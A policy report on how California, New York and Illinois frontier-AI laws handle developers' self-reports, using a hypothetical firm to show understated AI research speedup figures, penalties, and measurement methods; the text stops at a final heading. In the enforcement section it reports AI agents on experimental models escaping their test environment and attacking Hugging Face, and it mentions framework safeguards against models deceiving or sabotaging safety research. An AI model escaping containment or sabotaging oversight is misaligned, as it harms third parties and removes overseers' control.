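# Keeping AI developers' mandatory reports accurate: certification, penalties and outside checks

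## What AI developers must report and how a report can be wrong

A self-report is a document that the law requires a company to write about its own conduct or figures. The most familiar example is the income tax return. Factories also report their emissions, listed companies report their accounts, and aircraft makers report on the safety of new designs. The state requires these reports because the filer has much better access to the facts, but it must then decide how far to believe them.

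The largest AI developers must now make such reports too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish, and comply with, a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every three months by default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. The American bills that CSIS compared in *Toward a Federal Framework* set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

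California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have enacted laws with materially identical size tests, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, estimated that the California law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

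Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. AI research speedup is how many times faster a developer's AI research goes with its AI systems than it would without them. At a speedup of 3, a year's research takes four months. Governments want to know the figure because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, faster research could bring dangerous capabilities before the defences against them, and institutions already take years to respond to a new technology. Automation could also leave fewer humans checking the work.

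Outsiders cannot determine how large the speedup is. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the public evidence was split. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that capabilities had begun improving faster, while those of the independent group Epoch AI showed no recent change in pace. Neither California's law nor New York's requires disclosures specific to automated research. A federal bill from June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate such research. Chan and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting of selected measures, while the Institute for Progress would leave such reporting voluntary and reserve legal mandates for risk management and incidents.

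### Why the state relies on the developer's word

An environmental inspector can measure a factory's emissions by putting a probe in its chimney, but a regulator has no comparable way to check a claim about an unreleased model, because the model, the usage logs and most of the people who understand them are inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to this problem, in which the law leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies powers to verify.

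California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) explains on its page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center that reports became compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently when it was voluntary, and the public needs "timely and accurate information". A mandate produces reports on a schedule, but it doesn't make them accurate. Outside scrutiny ordinarily helps with accuracy, but developers submit the internal-use summaries confidentially, so the rival engineers and academics most likely to spot an implausible claim never see them.

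Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a reader who has only public information usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. They compare the arrangement to pupils checking their own homework. Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), identified this requirement as the significant new element.

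### Reasons to report low, and reasons to report high

In a hypothetical example, a law requires a developer called Larkmoor to report its AI research speedup every quarter, and a figure of 2 or more triggers an outside audit. Larkmoor would prefer to avoid the audit.

Real triggers are looser than this, but some already exist in the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue a list of safety goals once its models reach its automated-research threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, requires safeguards for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold while it is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, contrasts OpenAI's fivefold speedup threshold with Anthropic's twofold one and objects that OpenAI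 certifies the result itself. These promises are voluntary, but California requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. If a company writes such a threshold into that framework, its promise becomes a legal duty, which a high enough speedup figure would trigger.

Federal proposals could give developers more reason to underreport. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced on July 23, 2026 and referred to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A speedup figure would not trigger an order by itself, because the Secretary would have to make a written finding about risk. Still, a developer whose research depends on its internal models has reason to leave alarming numbers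 out of its reports. The Institute for Progress proposes something closer to a direct trigger, which it calls "pacing". Government and industry would set thresholds for automated research, and crossing one would prompt efforts to move computing power and staff to safety work or ordinary products.

A company might also report less candidly to avoid embarrassment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a company could attract regulatory scrutiny by admitting that it lets models work with little human oversight. They concede that publishing only high-level summaries protects the company's reputation with the public but cannot stop a regulator from finding the practice concerning.

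A developer that sells AI agents also has a reason to claim that they transform research, because the claim attracts investors and ambitious engineers. Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer strong results for marketing and recruiting and to leave out weak ones. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure, which no speedup law required, that staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. Larkmoor may therefore report a figure of 4 to investors and 1.6 to the regulator, and both may be accurate if they measure different things. Comparing the two figures is about the easiest check a regulator can make.

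### Four ways the report can be wrong

Suppose Larkmoor has three estimates of how much AI agents speed up its research. In a staff survey, researchers put the speedup at 4. In a timed trial, researchers finished matched tasks three times as fast with agents as without them. A comparison of whole projects with similar earlier ones gives only 1.6, because projects spend weeks waiting for computing time and agents can't shorten the wait. The measurement team weighs all three and tells the chief executive in a memo that its best estimate is 2.5.

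The first wrong report is a known lie. The chief executive reads the memo and files 1.5 as the company's best estimate.

A company can slant a report more subtly by choosing, among defensible methods, the one that gives the result it wants. Larkmoor files 1.6, names the whole-project method and describes it correctly, but it picked that method because it was the only one to come out below 2. Another company might have picked the same method for good reasons. Companies have wide room for such choices. Anthropic found that readers could take its own threshold, AI that compresses two years of progress into one, to mean a doubling of either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and it published a clearer definition. Its staff's fourfold gain is in productivity, and the gain in overall progress could be much smaller.

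In the omission case, Larkmoor files 1.8, which is the correct best estimate for work with its released models. Every sentence in the filing is true, but it leaves out an unreleased model that one team has used all quarter and that raises the company-wide figure to 2.5. Omission and slant often occur together, because a company that discloses all three estimates alongside its preferred one gives the regulator most of what it needs to correct the slant.

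The last kind is an honest error. A software fault gives a batch of projects the wrong start dates, so the figure in the memo itself is 1.9 instead of 2.5, and Larkmoor files 1.9 in good faith. Strictly, an understatement is a figure lower than the developer's own evidence supports, so the 1.9 is not one, but the audit still does not happen. Surveys can also cause honest errors, since Chan and colleagues note that staff may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it.

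From the regulator's desk the four filings are hard to tell apart: 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9, all under the line.

### What the filer knew, and what the law does about it

Law sorts wrong statements largely by the state of mind of the person who made them. Larkmoor's bad start dates can illustrate each one:

- Knowing: the manager has seen that the dates are wrong and files the figure anyway.
- Reckless: an engineer has warned that the dates look odd, and the manager, aware of a serious risk that the figure is false, files without checking.
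- Negligent: nobody noticed, but a reasonably careful company would have.
- No fault needed, which lawyers call strict liability: Larkmoor took every sensible precaution, the figure was still wrong, and the company is liable because it was wrong.

Some statutes use "willful", which usually means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful.

State of mind matters most in determining whether a case is civil or criminal. In a civil case the state, or sometimes a private party, seeks money or a court order, and usually has to show that its version is more likely than not. In a criminal case a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the defendant can go to prison, and for false statements the law normally requires knowledge or something close to it. The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of case. A developer that broke an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10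 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. Knowledge is the hard part to prove. To convict Larkmoor's chief executive, a prosecutor would need the memo and evidence that the chief executive read it.

A false statement also usually has to be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person relying on it. If Larkmoor files 1.6 when its evidence supports 1.7, the regulator would do nothing differently. If it files 1.9 when its evidence supports 2.1, the error is only slightly larger, but it determines whether an audit happens. California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only material ones and exempts those the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

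Certification is a signed statement by a named person, normally a company officer and sometimes under oath, that the report is accurate. Assurance is an independent party's stated conclusion about whether the report is accurate, and it can be limited or reasonable. For limited assurance, an auditor asks questions, looks for inconsistencies, and concludes that nothing they found suggests the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the underlying records and states an opinion, with high but not absolute confidence, that the report is right in all material respects. At Larkmoor, limited assurance might mean interviewing the measurement team. Reasonable assurance would mean comparing start dates in the project database with other records, which would reveal the fault.

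Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI audits and describe the first level as the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest can the auditor rule out materially significant deception, and neither of the top two is yet feasible. An AI audit today is therefore better able to find Larkmoor's bad dates than to uncover a determined effort by its executives to hide the memo.

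### Six tools

Lawmakers in other fields have used six main tools to keep self-reports accurate, and each reaches some of the four errors better than others.

| Tool | How it works | Errors it mainly aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | A named officer certifies the report and cannot easily plead ignorance later | Known lies; some honest errors, if the officer asks questions before signing |
| Liability | The law sets who answers for a wrong report, and for which state of mind | Known lies and misleading omissions; honest errors only under negligence or strict liability |
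| Fines | The size of the penalty changes whether a wrong report pays | Known lies, slanted choices and omissions, which someone can weigh up in advance |
| Outside auditors | An independent party recomputes or tests the figure | Honest errors and slanted choices; omissions, if the auditor has wide access |
| Whistleblowers | An employee takes inside knowledge to the authorities | Known lies and omissions |
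| Credit for correction | A company that finds and reports its own mistake gets a lighter penalty | Honest errors; omissions that the company discovers late |

Slanted choice is harder to police than the other ways a report can be wrong. Larkmoor's chief executive can certify the 1.6 figure honestly, or at least defensibly. An employee who objects can't point to a false sentence, only to a meeting at which somebody asked which method gave the lowest figure. Fines do little if no court will call the choice a violation, and an auditor who checks the figure will find that the whole-project method does give 1.6. An auditor can do more if the law has fixed the method beforehand or required an auditable measure, which is a figure that an outsider can recompute from records, such as the share of computing power that AI agents use. Larkmoor would then have much less to choose from, but a regulator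 given the computing-power figure would still have to work out what it implies about the speed of research.

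## The California, New York and Illinois laws: false-statement rules and penalties

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report its AI research speedup, but all three prohibit certain false statements. A state that caught a developer understating its speedup would have to rely mainly on those prohibitions. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state rewrote in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, except for its framework and audit duties, which start in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws share one core template. Many passages match word for word, so a gap in one law is usually a gap in all of them.

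### What the public sees and what only the state sees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to make much of their paperwork public. A developer that materially changes its frontier AI framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Its transparency reports summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

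Developers send other documents only to the state. They must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must regularly send it summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. An account of how far AI agents speed up a developer's research would most naturally appear in those summaries, because it concerns work inside the company. Incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the statute does not provide for a similar report on the summaries.

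It is also unclear who in California's government would check the summaries. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but not summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false summary, yet the summaries go to Cal OES, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The provision that lets Cal OES share material with other agencies lists incident reports and employees' reports but omits the summaries. The Attorney General could presumably still get them, by subpoena if necessary, but someone would first need a reason to look.

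New York and Illinois handled this better. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the summaries go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The office may forward them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sends them to the state's emergency management agency and makes the agency and the attorney general jointly responsible for keeping them secure, which implies that both have access.

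The laws also differ in smaller ways in what developers must file. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily. From 2028, it also requires a yearly independent audit, and the developer must publish the audit report with redactions.

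### What the false-statement clause covers

The false-statement clause has two parts, and New York and Illinois copied both from California. The first forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. The second forbids a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither part applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

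The clause covers any statement, wherever the developer makes it, so a blog post or testimony to a legislature counts as much as a confidential summary. The text also does not require the developer to have known that the statement was false. An attorney general could win a case over a careless falsehood, because honesty alone does not satisfy the exception.

The penalty sections apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law in all three states, but these sections set no penalty for doing so. Members of the public cannot sue for the penalties. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can. New York gives the power to its attorney general and states that the act creates no private right to sue.

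None of the three laws requires an executive to sign anything under oath, or a named officer to certify a framework, a transparency report or an internal-use summary, so nobody at the company personally vouches for the figures. New York and Illinois require large developers to name three contact people, but the main contact's job is to receive the state's questions. The only certifying signature in any of the laws is that of the lead auditor in Illinois, who certifies the audit's results. New York and Illinois officials will design the forms on which developers register, and they could perhaps add a signature there, but registration covers little beyond the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

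### The penalties, and how they shrank

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, missing or non-compliant document, unreported incident, or breach of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, up to $3 million for each later one | Same as New York; also covers failing to have the audit done |
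| Missing or false registration | No registration duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who imposes the penalty | Attorney General, through a civil suit | Attorney general, through a civil suit; the new state office for registration | Attorney general, through a civil suit; the emergency management agency for registration |

Unlike the other penalties, the daily charge grows until the company files or corrects its registration. A developer that gave New York a false office address and never corrected it would owe $365,000 after a year and pass $1 million in a little under three years. If a developer understated a risk in its summary, its maximum fine would not rise however long it left the understatement uncorrected, unless it repeated the statement.

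New York might be able to extend the penalty that accrues over time to more important facts. Its registration form must contain any information the state office requires, and the office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. On a broad reading, those powers could let the office demand a speedup figure or an auditable measure without a new statute. A developer would probably object that the legislature meant registration to cover only identity and ownership.

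Earlier versions of the California and New York bills had penalty ceilings ten times as high as those in the final laws. California's was $10 million. The New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, in which lawmakers agree to change a law after it is signed. According to the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the second chamber passed the amendment on March 11, 2026, and the governor signed it on March 27.

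Governor Kathy Hochul presented New York's agreed law as building on California's framework, so that the leading technology states would have a common benchmark. The amended act also repeats much of California's statement of purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

California's reasons are harder to find. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature favours "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks, and says it does not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. It doesn't explain why the ceiling for the largest companies should fall tenfold. Politics is a likelier explanation. Newsom had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the sponsors of its successor needed his signature. Illinois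 then adopted New York's reduced figures.

### Testing the clause on an understated speedup

In an earlier quarter, Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has evidence indicating that its AI research speedup is 2. It sends Cal OES an internal-use summary that gives the figure as 1.2. The company knows this is false, but whether it is illegal depends on the context in which the figure appears.

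Start with catastrophic risk. All three laws limit the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
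- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The speed of research is not on the list. If Larkmoor files the 1.2 without comment, its lawyers can call the number a fact about productivity. The Attorney General would answer that the law defines the document as a summary of a risk assessment, so any number in it must be there because it bears on risk. That answer is much stronger if Larkmoor draws a conclusion from the number. If Larkmoor writes that agents do little of the research, that people therefore still supervise most of it, and that a model has few chances to escape control, it is using the 1.2 to support a misleading claim about the third item on the list.

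The second part of the clause depends on what Larkmoor wrote in its framework. If the framework promises extra safeguards at a speedup of 2, a report of 1.2 amounts to a false statement that the company has not reached its threshold, and the clause plainly covers it. If the framework has no threshold for automated research, the second part does not apply. The laws require a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they let it choose the thresholds. This gives Larkmoor a reason to keep its framework vague, because a vaguer framework makes fewer statements illegal.

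An attorney general has two other grounds for a case. First, a developer commits a violation if it fails to transmit a "compliant document", and a summary that gives 1.2 when the underlying assessment gives 2 is arguably not compliant. The good-faith exception doesn't cover this violation, because it applies only to the false-statement clause. Second, if 2 triggers safeguards under the framework, Larkmoor breaks the law by failing to apply them, whatever it reported.

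Larkmoor can also argue that the falsehood was not material. No official in any of the three states has to act differently at a speedup of 2 than at 1.2, so the company can say the lie changed nothing. A law that attached a consequence to the figure, such as an audit, would largely defeat this argument.

So the clause might well not cover a false figure on its own, but it probably would cover one that supports a conclusion about loss of control or a framework threshold.

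Counting the violations is no easier, because none of the statutes defines a single violation. The simplest reading is that each false summary is one violation, so Larkmoor would face at most $1 million in California for one summary. If it reports the 1.2 for four quarters, the maximum is $4 million. If it sends the same four summaries to New York and Illinois once their laws apply, each of those states can add up to $10 million: $1 million for the first summary and $3 million for each of the other three. The maximum across the three states is then $24 million.

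Even that sum assumes that a "subsequent" violation means any later one. If a court decided that the higher ceiling applies only after an earlier finding of liability, the ceiling for every summary would stay at $1 million and the total would be $12 million. An attorney general might instead seek a higher total by charging one summary as three violations: a false statement about risk, a false statement about compliance and a non-compliant document. A court could easily treat all three as one act. The gap between 1.2 and 2 affects the total only through severity, which helps to set the fine below the ceiling.

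### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of its taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over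 long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

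This dispute shows how the state laws can fail even when all the relevant documents are public. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it once a dispute was possible, and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. If its reading is reasonable, the good-faith exception covers its claim of compliance. A dispute over a speedup threshold would probably go the same way, and less of the evidence would be public.

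The Midas Project made a second, simpler set of allegations in September. In May 2026 OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any category. The Midas Project counted at least three breaches.

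OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulatory requirements. That reply doesn't cover loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, as the Midas Project pointed out. It also fits poorly with the statute, which requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The company may have assigned tiers internally, and the outcome could depend on whether the framework promised to publish them. Still, an outsider can check this allegation by looking for the tiers in the system cards, the documents the company publishes about each model, whereas the earlier allegation depended on how to interpret a sentence.

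The possible fine is small whether violations are counted by release or by missing category. One violation per release would make it $3 million. Counting each missing category separately, if a court allowed it, would give 12 violations and a $12 million fine.

### What the attorneys general have done

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end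 of September. California's Attorney General said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

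That accusation, of misleading the public about safety, is close to what SB 53's false-statement clause prohibits. But the complaint's title page cites two older state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and not SB 53's penalty section. By early December 2026, no attorney general had announced a suit seeking the SB 53 penalty.

The older laws are attractive to the state because SB 53's penalty section provides only for a capped fine, while the complaint also seeks court orders that would force OpenAI to change its conduct. Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, within limits. In the same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks orders against all five. SB 53 expressly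 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. A developer deciding whether to distort a report therefore has to consider more than SB 53's $1 million maximum fine, although neither suit has yet produced a ruling.

### Whether the ceilings are too low

Starting with low penalties is reasonable for several reasons. These laws use terms that no court has interpreted, and they punish some unintentional mistakes. If a court could impose $30 million for a misjudged sentence, companies would have lawyers review every summary, and the state would receive less information in more careful language. High fines could also weaken the frameworks, because each company writes its own and would have more reason to promise little. Legislators also worry that developers will move away, and a state acting alone has more reason to worry about this than Congress would.

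The worry that developers will leave is weaker than it looks. New York's act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer would have to give up its New York customers, as well as close its office there, to escape the law. OpenAI's behaviour is also some evidence. It had opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It may have had self-serving reasons, but a company planning to leave the state would be unlikely to ask for this.

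The argument about honest mistakes is better, but the good-faith exception already protects a developer that was careful but wrong. The low ceiling also protects everyone else, including the Larkmoor executive who has read the memo and files 1.2 anyway. For the smallest company the penalties cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The company owes the fine only if somebody finds the memo, and no official has a stated duty to review the summary.

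All three laws set the same maximum penalty for careless errors and known lies, and leave courts to adjust the amount based on severity. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, even for the worst lie. Legislators could have kept that low ceiling for careless errors and set a much higher one for known lies.

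## The AI research speedup figure: what a developer would be certifying

Larkmoor can count what its researchers did with AI agents in a quarter, but it can only estimate what the same people would have done without them. The speedup figure compares the two, so it depends on the method used to make the estimate. Honest people who choose different methods can get figures on opposite sides of a threshold.

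The word "research" is also ambiguous. A developer's staff may write eight times as much code, get two or three times as much useful work done, and speed up the next model by much less, because computing time still limits experiments. Published figures mostly measure coding or researchers' productivity, but governments mainly want to know how fast the models themselves improve.

### Asking the staff

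The easiest way to estimate the speedup is a questionnaire. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain was the median answer from 130 employees it surveyed in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

The speedup figure depends heavily on what people are asked. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, surveyed people about their AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true because people give agents jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. The figure also depends on the choice of average, and a company could truthfully publish either the median or the mean. A forum post by wunan quotes a critic of an Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 and a mean above 3.

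A single answer can also shift the result of a small survey. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a negative one. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

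### Timing people with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids relying on impressions. Programmers list real tasks they need to do, and the experimenters randomly choose the tasks on which AI is allowed, then compare the times. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools and the measured slowdown are long out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust staff surveys.

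METR then repeated the exercise with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence lowers the measured speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. It could not measure time properly for developers who ran several agents at once, because a task that takes an agent an hour may take only five minutes of the developer's time. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial could not give a dependable figure.

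An AI company could avoid such refusals by ordering its staff to take part. But some of its most expensive employees would have to work without agents for weeks, and the trial would still time separate tasks rather than the months-long projects that produce a better model.

### Testing the models

Benchmarks measure what a model can do without researchers' help. The best-known summary is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To build the scale, METR paid programmers to do the tasks and timed them, according to Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds and GPT-5's was around three hours.

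In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also found that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks can no longer show how much better the next model is. Harder tasks are slow to calibrate, because a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days. Much research also has no answer that a computer can check.

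Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues, whose paper proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, note that scores may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. A model that can do a 27-hour task doesn't save 27 hours if no one gives it the task, or if checking the result takes two days.

### Counting code

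Companies can count how much of their code AI writes, and they often publish the number. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report 75% or more. Google's figure was 50% at the start of the year.

Anthropic also reports that its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a note published by METR (2026), its researcher Kwa calculated what the eightfold rise would imply for researchers' productivity.

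Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the other half of their work gets no faster. Under the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula, their output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83. Other assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work give factors of 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the range falls to 2.33–2.66.

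All of these exceed 2, but they depend on the new code being as useful as the old. AI-written code can be wordier, and some of it tests ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before. Kwa says in his note that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In the most pessimistic model, coding is useless without a fixed amount of other work. Since that other work takes up half the working day, even instant coding could only double output. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code could not occur in that model unless much of the extra code was surplus.

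### Measuring the pace of progress

Another approach is to measure whether models are improving faster than before, without looking at how people work. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. Neither figure measures an AI research speedup, because a discovery such as a new training method can speed up progress without AI having done the research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained in a new way.

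In the most thorough attempt so far, METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for the eleven weeks to the end of October 2026. The team interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

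METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which reduces the 1.9 to about 1.7. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had earlier raised that possibility for Mythos. But researchers already used AI during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all could give a higher figure.

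METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR's evaluators had inside access, yet METR said a speedup figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. With that much uncertainty, a company can't reasonably certify a figure to one decimal place as a fact.

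### From faster researchers to faster progress

Much of the disagreement is over how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean a gain of around 40x, which it considers far too high. Its own guess is that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough, and it reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying a figure of around eight.

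The choice among these views greatly affects the figure a developer would file. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, each view implies one exponent. The same fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey then becomes an overall speedup of 1.8 on the Redwood author's guess, 1.6 on the AI Futures number and 1.3 on Anthropic's. The company could not tell from its own records which is right, because nobody has yet observed researchers working 40 times as fast.

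### One quarter, three figures

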